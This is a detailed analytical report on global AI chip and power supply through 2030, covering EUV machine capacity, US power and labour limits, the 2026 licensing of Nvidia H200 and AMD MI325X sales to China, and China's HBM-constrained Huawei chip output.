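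A reasonable estimate for 2030 combines several of these changes. With ASML's faster schedule, chipmakers would have 530 to 580 machines at the end of 2028. If the machines average 100 wafers an hour and half of their time goes to AI, they could produce 100 to 110 GW of chips a year, or 70 to 80 GW if memory needs also double. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said he wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 GW a year. Patel calls Altman's target reasonable because it is only a quarter of 200 GW, but it would be about half to three-quarters of these lower estimates.

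Gigawatts are also a poor measure of how much computing the machines allow. Doubling the power used by each square millimeter of silicon would turn 200 GW of chips into 400 GW but, by Patel's estimate, add only about 20 percent more computing. Better chip designs, by contrast, get more computing from each gigawatt. If computing per watt keeps improving by 40 percent a year, a gigawatt of chips from 2030 will do nearly four times as much computing as one from 2026.

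Older plants could add chips without using EUV machines for the processors. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that Nvidia's A100, made on a 7-nanometer process, does about 300 trillion operations a second, while the Blackwell B100 does just over 1,000 trillion in the same number format. This threefold gap might be acceptable if TSMC has roughly as many 7-nanometer wafers as 3-nanometer ones.

Patel replied that the real gap is much larger, because big models run on hundreds of chips at once. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighboring chips, and a tenth of that between racks. Smaller, weaker chips have to send more data over the slower links. When serving DeepSeek's model at 100 tokens a second, Blackwell is about 20 times as fast as Hopper, the generation that includes the H100.

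But Hopper and Blackwell use the same generation of manufacturing process, so better design must account for most of that difference. A new chip designed for 7-nanometer plants could recover some of it, as Patel accepts. It would still use more electricity for the same computation and need high-bandwidth memory, which accounts for much of the EUV lithography. Older plants are therefore more useful as a supplement when power is plentiful than as a way around the limit.

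Memory makers may need fewer EUV passes if they build memory cells in vertical layers, a design known as 3D DRAM. Patel expects 3D DRAM at the end of the decade or early in the next, and plants would need extensive refitting first, so it is unlikely to change the total much by 2030.

### Whether power can keep up

Patel says power won't be the main limit, though he doesn't think it will be easy to supply. He adds 20 to 30 percent to 200 GW of IT capacity for cooling and other losses, which brings the need to 240 to 260 GW. A 20 percent reserve raises that to about 300 GW of new generating capacity every year.

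The three makers of large gas turbines could produce about 60 GW of turbines a year, according to a SemiAnalysis figure cited by Dwarkesh Patel. AI companies won't get all of that, and even the full amount would cover only a fifth of the need. Dylan Patel expects smaller generators and solar panels with batteries to supply hundreds of gigawatts in total by the end of the decade. He also thinks batteries and plants that run only at peak times could free up 20 percent of the American grid, or about 200 GW, although he admits regulations make this difficult.

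These totals accumulate over several years, while the 200 GW of chips would arrive every year, so they are less reassuring than they sound. If the other generators supplied 300 GW by 2030 and the grid freed up all 200 GW of its spare capacity, together they would power about two years of chips at Patel's ceiling. The grid's spare capacity can be used only once, and firm orders for on-site generators came to only 75 GW in September 2026.

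The table shows what lower levels of chip production would require. The figures include an extra 25 percent for losses but leave out the reserve. The calculations are based on 70 percent of the chips going to the United States and a gigawatt still costing $50 billion.

| New IT capacity a year | Power at the sites | American part | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 GW | 65 GW | 46 GW | $2.6 trillion |
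| 100 GW | 125 GW | 88 GW | $5 trillion |
| 200 GW | 250 GW | 175 GW | $10 trillion |

During the boom of the early 2000s, American companies added roughly 40 GW of power plants a year. Powering the American share of 52 GW of new chips a year would require slightly more than that. Production of 100 GW would require about twice the early-2000s rate, and 200 GW more than four times. Patel's claim that power won't be the limit is therefore most convincing if chip production stays far below his ceiling. At around 100 GW a year, power in the United States could become as scarce as chips, even if other countries had some to spare.

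Companies could respond by building more data centers abroad. Patel says construction is speeding up in Australia, Malaysia, Indonesia and India, and thinks the world could eventually add a terawatt of power a year. Worldwide, chips are more likely than electricity to limit computing in 2030, but it is much less certain which will limit an American company that wants its computers in the United States.

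### Workers and money

Construction workers may run short before fuel or generators do. At the peak of construction, about 5,000 people worked on the 1.2 GW site at Abilene. If each site took two years to build, finishing 100 GW every year would mean having 200 GW under construction at once, which would take more than 800,000 workers at Abilene's ratio. The United States has about 800,000 electricians, though many of the workers on a site have other trades.

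Patel calls labor a "humongous constraint" and expects electricians' wages to double or triple. His main remedy is to move work into factories, mostly in Asia, which would ship whole rows of servers with the power, cooling and network connections already installed. Each site would then need fewer workers, but the first companies to try this may face delays.

Cost may be a tighter limit than any of these. Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned about $600 billion of capital spending in 2026, including deposits and construction for later years. A hundred gigawatts would cost about eight times as much. Epoch AI argued in 2024 that spending trillions of dollars could be justified if AI could do much of the work that people are paid about $60 trillion a year to do. Investors would have to believe something like that well before 2030, since chipmakers are already talking to ASML about the machines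 they want that year.

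## The licenses to sell Nvidia and AMD chips to China

Chinese AI companies need permission from two governments to buy American chips. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the United States approved the sale of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to them, but China's government let very few in. By November about 600,000 of Nvidia's chips were in storage in Hong Kong during a worldwide shortage.

### From the 2022 controls to the H200

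In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring an export license for chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, for China. A second rule in 2023 ended those sales by limiting processing power regardless of connection speed. It also covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese company couldn't avoid the controls by having a subsidiary in Singapore buy the chips. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters of this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

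Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, which had fast memory but much less processing power. The Trump administration blocked sales in April 2025, then allowed them that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue. But according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China*, the Chinese government banned H20 imports and told local companies to give priority to Huawei's chips. Some experts thought Beijing was bargaining for a better American chip.

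On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the sales. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, and it is about six times as powerful as the H20.

The government collects its share as a tariff. According to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, chips made abroad must enter the United States and incur a 25 percent duty before they can go to China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip sold to China has to cross the Pacific twice. The government probably requires this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

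### The conditions on a license

Until January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed applications to sell these chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning it rejected them unless there was a strong reason not to. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect that day, replaced this with case-by-case review for chips below two limits.

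One limit is that a chip's "total processing performance" must be under 21,000. BIS calculates this by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can do each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the limit just above it. The other limit is that memory bandwidth must be under 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's main Blackwell chips reach about 8,000, and Rubin's bandwidth is higher still, so neither qualifies.

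The exporter also has to meet several conditions:

| Subject | What the exporter must show |
|---|---|
| American buyers | The exports won't delay American orders or take foundry capacity from chips meant for American users |
| Volume | China will get no more than half as much of a chip's computing power as American customers have received since it went on sale |
| Use | The chips aren't for military, intelligence or weapons use |
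| Remote users | The buyer screens anyone who rents the chips, and the exporter lists renters from China, Russia, Iran and five other places |
| Testing | An independent American laboratory has checked each shipment, at least by sampling |

The military condition uses BIS's own definitions. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies that it says have ties to the Chinese military, but being on that list doesn't automatically stop a company from getting chips.

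### The records released in November

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the license records public on November 19, 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure ever made under the Export Control Reform Act. According to a BIS summary dated May 11, cited in J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 H200s and MI325Xs to China, and BIS had approved 879,868 under 21 applications. Nvidia had applied on December 19, almost four weeks before the new rule took effect, to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone.

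| Buyer | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| All other buyers | About 608,000 |

The committee highlighted these four companies because they are on the Pentagon's list, so they may not be the largest buyers. Trivium China's *US approves Chinese firms to buy Nvidia H200s* (2026) also names ByteDance and JD.com among ten approved buyers, each reportedly limited to 75,000 chips. If that limit is right, Tencent's 150,000 probably combines approvals for several of its companies.

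The four companies account for 31 percent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done a serious security review, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). However, the Pentagon added some of the approved buyers to its list only after they had been licensed.

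Nvidia and AMD described the risk that someone would divert the chips as "low" in every application. But Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast called fake companies and suspected fronts for smuggling. The New York Times had reported that their offices were empty and that they had ties to sanctioned companies. Mast said it would be a "tremendous concern" if BIS had approved sales to them, but he did not say that it had.

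The records show that BIS approved only about one chip in four, which Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon saw as a sign of restraint. The volume limit may be a better explanation. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* estimated in early 2026 that the new rule would let China buy up to 900,000 H200-class chips. If that is right, BIS approved almost as many as the rule allowed. Introl sells data center services and its estimate is rough, but even if it is wrong, the low approval rate isn't good evidence of careful screening. The 3.4 million chips requested may also overstate what Chinese companies would have bought, because buyers often order more than they need in a shortage.

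As of May, the approved licenses were labeled "Approved, not shipped", so the records can't show how many chips China received later.

### Why so few chips reached China

American paperwork caused some of the delay at first. Nvidia got its first license, for a small number of H200s, in February. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026) reported that the company left China out of its sales forecast because it didn't know whether Beijing would allow the imports. In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified that no H200s had gone to China, and Senator Chris Coons then wrote to him asking for exact numbers. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026) also cited Bloomberg reporting that a "bureaucratic bottleneck" was holding up the administration's chip exports. Nvidia later said that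 the licensing process had taken more than half a year.

By May, the US had approved the sales, but the chips still had not shipped. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) attributed this partly to Beijing's security concerns. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House committee that shipments had begun but that there had been "very few". *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described July deliveries as negligible, even though more companies had received licenses.

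Every purchase needs approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Chinese officials had conflicting aims, because keeping Nvidia out protects Huawei's sales but leaves AI companies short of chips for training new models. In July, Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) reported that analysts thought Beijing was allowing limited purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

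The first sizable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that a few other companies might soon get similar amounts. Chinese regulators wanted the companies to keep most of their licensed chips off the mainland and steered them toward Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough power to run the chips.

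In November, *Таможня не даёт добро* (Авдеев, 2026) summarized a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were stored in Hong Kong. Chinese technology companies wanted them, but Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

### Nvidia stops shipping

On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia also left Chinese data center sales out of its next-quarter forecast.

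Politics in Washington may have contributed to the halt. Nvidia's new chairman, Harvey Jones, said the board recognized that national security was changing the company's market, according to a Bloomberg report published by Deccan Chronicle as *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia also set up a board committee on export controls and related risks that day, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). But Beijing's refusal would have been reason enough, since Nvidia gained little by adding to a stock of 600,000 chips that few customers could import.

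Kress said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. If an H200 costs $25,000 to $30,000, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips, at least four times the August deliveries. Imports may have risen after August, and some of these chips may have stayed in Hong Kong, which American export rules treat as part of China. Either way, $2.4 billion is far too little to pay for 600,000 chips, so Nvidia or its distributors probably still owned most of those in storage.

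### What full delivery would add

An H200 draws up to 700 watts and an MI325X up to 1,000. The published totals combine the two, so the table gives a range, with the low end for all H200s and the high end for all MI325Xs. Site power is 2.44 times chip power, the ratio Epoch AI calculated for a newer generation. Older servers are less efficient, so the real figures could be somewhat higher.

| Chips | Number | Power of the chips | Power at the site |
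|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered to ByteDance and Tencent by August | About 20,000 | 0.014 GW | 0.03 GW |
| H200s stored in Hong Kong in November | About 600,000 | 0.4 GW | 1 GW |
| Approved by BIS | 879,868 | 0.6–0.9 GW | 1.5–2.1 GW |
| Requested | 3,444,160 | 2.4–3.4 GW | 5.9–8.4 GW |

The stored chips need a gigawatt of power, roughly a tenth of Hong Kong's peak electricity demand, which helps explain why the city couldn't take them. A gigawatt would be a modest addition on the mainland, where power is much easier to get.

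All the approved chips would need 3 to 4 percent of the roughly 55 GW of power that the world's AI chips needed in 2026. Their share of the world's AI computing would be smaller, because the H200 does less computing per watt than newer chips. Rasgon called the H200 shipments "a rounding error" compared with the whole market, which is about right for the world as a whole.

The approvals were large for China. Introl estimated that 900,000 H200-class chips were twice what Chinese plants could produce in 2026. If so, full delivery would have tripled the number of new chips available to Chinese companies that year, not counting smuggled chips or chips rented abroad. The approved chips would need about as much power as the 1.9 GW that all of OpenAI's computing used at the end of 2025, although more than one Chinese company would share them. Tencent's 150,000 chips alone would be one and a half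 times the number xAI first installed at Colossus 1.

China received only a small part of this. Even if all the chips in Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales reached the mainland, they would need less than 0.2 GW of site power.

### Whether the sales took chips from American buyers

TSMC makes both the H200 and Blackwell on its older 5-nanometer family of processes, not on N3, the process in shortest supply. Both chips also use the same generation of high-bandwidth memory. A Blackwell GPU joins two processors, each about the size of the H200's, so the 880,000 approved chips, if all were H200s, would take about as much processor silicon as 440,000 Blackwells.

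The H200s would also use more than enough memory for 440,000 Blackwells, since two H200s have 282 gigabytes (141 each) and an original Blackwell has 192. At up to 1,200 watts each, 440,000 Blackwells would fill a little over 0.9 GW of IT capacity. American buyers could have lost at most that much, which is about 5 percent of what Patel expected the United States to add in 2026.

The actual loss depends on what Nvidia would have made instead. It could have ordered more Blackwells, and TSMC could have converted some of the 5-nanometer tools to N3. But finished H200s can't be turned into Blackwells, and by August Nvidia was reportedly holding around 500,000 H200s that it had built largely for China. Building those chips probably took wafers away from other uses, but selling them to China in the autumn didn't take any more.

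Nvidia could also have offered the finished H200s to American customers. H200 rental prices were still rising in late November, so Nvidia would probably have found buyers.

BIS tried to prevent this kind of displacement by making exporters certify that their sales to China wouldn't delay American orders. However, the rule allows for "normal lead times", which grow during a long shortage, so an American customer who waits a year for chips may not count as delayed if everyone else waits a year too. The certification on production also covers only foundry capacity and not memory, which was at least as scarce in 2026 and which the H200 uses in large amounts.

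In November, the stored chips were helping neither country. At the mid-October rate of $2.74 an hour, 600,000 H100s running all year would earn about $14 billion. If Nvidia gave up on China and sold the stored chips elsewhere, a buyer with unused buildings already supplied with a gigawatt of power could put them to use within months.

### The arguments over selling

Huang argued for years that Nvidia should be free to sell in China. In April 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the United States. Supporters of sales say the revenue pays for American research and that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips will keep writing software for them. Without those chips, they argue, the developers would adapt their software to Huawei's chips, which Huawei could later sell to other countries.

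The US government also earns money from the sales. At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, all the approved sales would be worth $22 billion to $26 billion, and the government's quarter share would be about $6 billion. Its share of the $2.4 billion of sales that Nvidia reported would have been about $0.6 billion.

The Trump administration also argues that the chips are generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). This is true, but it matters less during a shortage. American companies were paying more to rent H100s in late 2026 than in the spring, and the H200 is a better chip. Chinese companies can't legally buy anything newer from Nvidia, so an H200 is worth even more to them.

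Opponents say that the chips will help the Chinese military and reduce the American lead in AI. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said the administration's approach had put national security and the country's technological edge "at risk". Even if every buyer is an ordinary internet company, American officials can't easily check who rents its computers or what models trained on them are later used for. BIS requires exporters to collect this information, but the exporters get it from the Chinese buyer.

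The argument about the American lead is easier to assess. If Chinese companies are short of chips rather than power, each H200 they receive adds computing they couldn't otherwise get. An extra 1.5 to 2 GW wouldn't bring them level with the United States, but it could support much larger training runs than they can manage now. Huang would reply that a ban speeds up Huawei's progress, so the lead shrinks later anyway.

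Beijing's policy in 2026 is evidence against the idea that sales keep China dependent on American chips. The government admitted a few chips to help with training and kept the rest of the market for Chinese manufacturers. Companies that expect to lose access to Nvidia's chips again have good reason to prepare for Huawei's, even while they use the H200s they have. Selling on those terms would relieve China's shortage during the years when it is worst, without preventing a switch to Chinese chips. The same policy has limited the damage that opponents of the sales fear, because chips held in Hong Kong warehouses can't be used for training.

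### Congress and the November rule

The GAIN AI Act would have given American customers the right to buy chips before chipmakers sold them to China. The Senate included it in its annual defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final version that December. The January rule also aims to protect American buyers, but it relies on the exporter's certification.

Mast's AI Overwatch Act would make the administration notify Congress before AI chips go to China and let Congress block the sale. His committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January, Roll Call (2026) reported. It still needed to pass the full House and the Senate, and the White House opposed it. In November, Mast was using the older Export Control Reform Act to publish licenses that BIS had approved months earlier. Another bill would give BIS more staff to review applications. Huang and Lutnick agreed in November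 to testify before the Senate Banking Committee.

The administration has meanwhile restricted Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. They couldn't buy a Blackwell, even through a foreign subsidiary, but they could rent one in a data center that someone else owned in a third country. On November 16, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule against this, which took effect three days later. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

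Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center in any country if it provides "significant" computing to Chinese-owned companies. They also need a license to send nearly all advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American.

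Rented computing may have mattered more to Chinese AI companies than the H200 licenses did, because it gave them access to newer chips and didn't require Beijing's approval for imports. The rule could therefore worsen their shortage more than Nvidia's halt. It will also affect companies with no Chinese customers. Patel saw data center construction speeding up in places including Malaysia and Indonesia, and a local developer there with a finished building and a grid connection may now have to wait for an American license before installing chips.

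## China's ample electricity and limited chip supply

China could power far more AI computing than its chip supply allows. In 2025 it added about 540 GW of generating capacity, roughly ten times as much as the United States and three times the net American increase since 2010. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

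### How much electricity AI could use

The 540 GW figure overstates China's advantage, because about 435 GW was wind and solar. The new Chinese capacity counts as around 150 GW under PJM's percentages for each type of plant. That is still large compared with the United States, where CSIS found no growth since 2010 using the same method.

China used about 10.4 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 1,190 GW, compared with roughly 500 GW in the United States. Its consumption grew by about 5 percent that year, or 55 GW. That increase was about as much power as all the world's AI chips needed in 2026.

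AI uses very little of China's electricity. 정 (2026), in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*, reports an October estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, that Chinese companies will have computing power equal to 4.6 million H100s at the end of 2026. About 24 percent is in other countries, which leaves 3.5 million H100-equivalents in China. An H100 needs about 1.7 kilowatts at the site, and Huawei's chips need more for the same work, so the total is probably 6 to 9 GW, less than 1 percent of China's average electricity use. A fifth of one year's growth in China's electricity consumption is 11 GW, which would be enough to more than double its AI computing.

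National totals can hide local shortages, as they do in the United States. Much of China's new wind and solar power is in the north and west, far from the coastal cities. Hong Kong couldn't power the Nvidia chips stored there. But a company can train models wherever power is available. China's coal plants also run only about half the time, so they could supply more.

### Chinese chip output in 2026

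Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It based this estimate on how much memory Huawei could get. The computing figures below are based on each chip's speed.

| Chip | Number | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory similar to that in phones, probably Chinese | About 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Korean HBM, plus some smuggled in 2025 | About 340,000 |
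| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | About 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | About 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | About 880,000 |

Epoch expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in the same year, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore make a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the computing power. Across Epoch's range of estimates, Huawei's share is at most 6 percent.

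Other forecasts differ mostly because they count different kinds of memory. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected Chinese HBM to be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends in 2026, close to Epoch's 240,000. They thought Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in total without more foreign HBM, because they considered phone-type memory unsuitable for leading AI models. But Huawei used phone-type memory in the 950PR, which it designed for the stage when a model reads the user's prompt. That stage needs a lot of calculation but less memory speed.

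Even Huawei's past output is uncertain. It reportedly made 200,000 of its 910B chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, while Patel and colleagues counted 507,000 Ascends, most of them 910Bs. For 2026, Epoch's figure matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* also mentions a plan to roughly double production. These reports support the estimate only modestly, since Huawei could miss its target. JP Morgan analysts estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from wafer to finished chip, compared with three for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, so a problem in the spring can cut deliveries at the end of the year.

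Totals in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* suggest that Huawei accounts for nearly four-fifths of the computing power Chinese chip designers have delivered so far. If that share holds, all Chinese designers will produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or 5 percent of Nvidia's output. JP Morgan estimates that Cambricon, a Huawei rival, may make 300,000 to 350,000 chips, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. If those chips are as fast as Cambricon's earlier ones, they would amount to only about 80,000 to 90,000 H100-equivalents.

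The H200 licenses also look less important under Epoch's figures. By its estimate of Chinese output, the approved American chips would have roughly doubled China's new supply for 2026, rather than tripling it as Introl's lower estimate implied.

### Controls on machines, foundries and memory

ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. SMIC, China's leading foundry, instead uses ASML's older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints the finest layers in several passes. This takes longer and creates more chances for defects. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as TSMC's N3.

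In an example from Epoch, if 70 percent of the small phone chips made with a process work, only 12 percent of the largest AI processors made with it would. Huawei gave up computing power per chip so that it could make more chips. Its 910C joins two processors of about 665 square millimeters each, while the newer 950 joins two of about 400. By the yield formula used earlier for new plants, the smaller size would nearly double the yield in Epoch's example, from 18 to 35 percent.

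Even so, SMIC probably has enough wafers. At a 35 percent yield, one wafer produces about 25 of the new Ascend processors, so the 1.07 million that Epoch forecasts would take roughly 3,600 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's advanced capacity to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026. The Ascends would use less than a tenth of that capacity, though SMIC also needs it for phone chips and other designers' products. JP Morgan is more cautious about SMIC's output.

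American rules also stop TSMC from making AI chips for Huawei, but Huawei got around them through a shell company. It obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend processors from TSMC, enough for over 1.4 million 910Cs, and relied partly on that stock in 2024 and 2025. Epoch expects the stock to run out in 2026. The November rule that restricts rented computing also tightens checks on foundries. According to Morrison Foerster, it narrows the ways a foundry can show that a chip from certain foreign designers isn't a controlled AI chip.

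High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest limit on China's production of AI chips. The US announced controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, but gave companies until the end of the month to comply, and Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that time. China had accumulated 13 million stacks in all, which Patel and colleagues calculated was enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. They expected SMIC to make enough processors in 2025 for about 1.5 million Ascend chips, nearly twice as many as they expected Huawei to ship.

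China's requests in 2025 trade talks also suggest that memory is its main shortage. Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. Governments don't always ask for what they need most, but this request is consistent with the surplus of processors and with Huawei's decision to build half its 2026 chips without HBM.

### What could ease the shortage, and when

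Huawei can't rely on stockpiled foreign parts after 2026. About two-fifths of the computing power in Epoch's forecast for Huawei depends on stockpiled or smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so output could fall in 2027 unless Huawei finds more HBM or makes more chips with slower memory.

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is the country's main hope for producing its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. The company has money to expand. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.8 billion, seven times as much as a year earlier, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) in the Chinese state-run Global Times. But high prices for ordinary memory contributed to that revenue, and they also make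 it costly for CXMT to switch wafers to HBM.

With Chinese HBM alone, Epoch expects Huawei to reach about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, only slightly more than it makes from all sources in 2026. Nvidia would by then be making nearly 100 million. Two things explain the gap:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei using Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
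| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

Memory is by far the larger problem in 2026, but by 2028 the weakness of the chips matters almost as much. That weakness comes mainly from lithography controls, so those controls become more important as CXMT expands. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also projects that the gap between the best American and Chinese chips will widen, reaching a factor of 17 by 2027. Like Epoch, it relies on the two companies' published plans, so the two studies are not independent.

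More smuggling wouldn't close the gap either. If Huawei spent over $40 billion to smuggle ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese plants supplied to it, its output would reach 11 percent of Nvidia's. In Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, in which China's memory makers expand much faster than expected, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia should make in 2028.

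A Chinese EUV machine would come later still. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to make many of them. ASML took five to seven years to go from working machines to mass production, which suggests that China would reach mass production in the early 2030s at the earliest. Patel is more confident that China will make its own DUV machines by 2030, perhaps 100 a year, though he calls that number "a shot in the dark".

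Huawei also plans to stack processors vertically, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Two layers made on an older process can fit as many transistors per square millimeter of chip area as one layer made on a newer process. Most of the tools for bonding the layers aren't subject to American controls. Huawei started with phone chips in 2026, but its first stacked AI chip isn't due until 2030, because large processors run hotter and have more defects.

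### Using more electricity to make up for weaker chips

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 combines many weak chips into a powerful system. It connects 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks with optical cables, so software can treat them as one machine. Nvidia's comparable system in 2025 was the GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 Blackwell GPUs in one rack. The power figures are SemiAnalysis estimates from 2025.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
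|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 |
| Trillions of 16-bit operations a second | About 300,000 | About 180,000 |
| HBM | 49 terabytes | 14 terabytes |
| Data each chip can send the others per second | 0.4 terabytes | 0.9 terabytes |
| Power | About 560 kilowatts | About 145 kilowatts |

Huawei's CloudMatrix system does about 1.7 times as much computing as Nvidia's NVL72 rack but draws 3.9 times as much power, so each calculation takes 2.3 times as much electricity. China can easily afford the extra electricity. Replacing a gigawatt of NVL72 racks with CloudMatrix systems that do the same amount of computing would require an extra 1.3 GW of IT capacity, or 1.8 GW at the site. At $50 per megawatt-hour, the added electricity would cost about $0.8 billion a year, compared with roughly $10 billion to rent a gigawatt of Nvidia's chips.

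The same replacement would take about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, slightly more than all the AI chips Huawei expects to make in 2026. They would need nearly all of the 13 million HBM stacks that China stockpiled. For the same computing power, the Ascends use over twice as much HBM as Nvidia's chips and more than two and a half times as much processor silicon. Extra electricity can make up for an inefficient chip, but this approach uses more HBM and processor silicon, which China lacks.

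To match the 20 GW of IT capacity that Patel expected the United States to add in 2026, China would need about 32 million 910Cs, more than 20 times Huawei's output. Their data centers would draw 65 GW, a little more than one year's growth in Chinese electricity use. China could plausibly supply that power within a couple of years, but it could not supply that many chips in that time.

Huawei's chips are also falling further behind Nvidia's in energy efficiency. Nvidia claims that Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell. If that were true of every task and Huawei made no progress, Huawei's chips would need about 12 times as much power as Nvidia's for the same work. The real gap should be smaller, but power would no longer be a minor cost.

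Linking more chips has its own limits. Huawei planned to ship a system with 8,192 chips at the end of 2026, but the system's network can't carry full traffic between all of them at once, so programmers have to arrange the work so that most communication is between neighboring chips. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

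### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies don't depend only on Chinese chips. In the spring of 2026, ChinaTalk added up all the sources it could find:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 0.6–1.8 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 0.90 million | 0.56–1.1 million |
| Imported legally | 0.46 million | 0.40–0.57 million |
| Smuggled | 0.45 million | 0.19–1.3 million |
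| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing Chinese AI services need, also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement offers only limited support for the figure because the second estimate is sensitive to its assumption that 20 percent of the chips are working at any moment. Changing that share by one percentage point shifts the total by 186,000.

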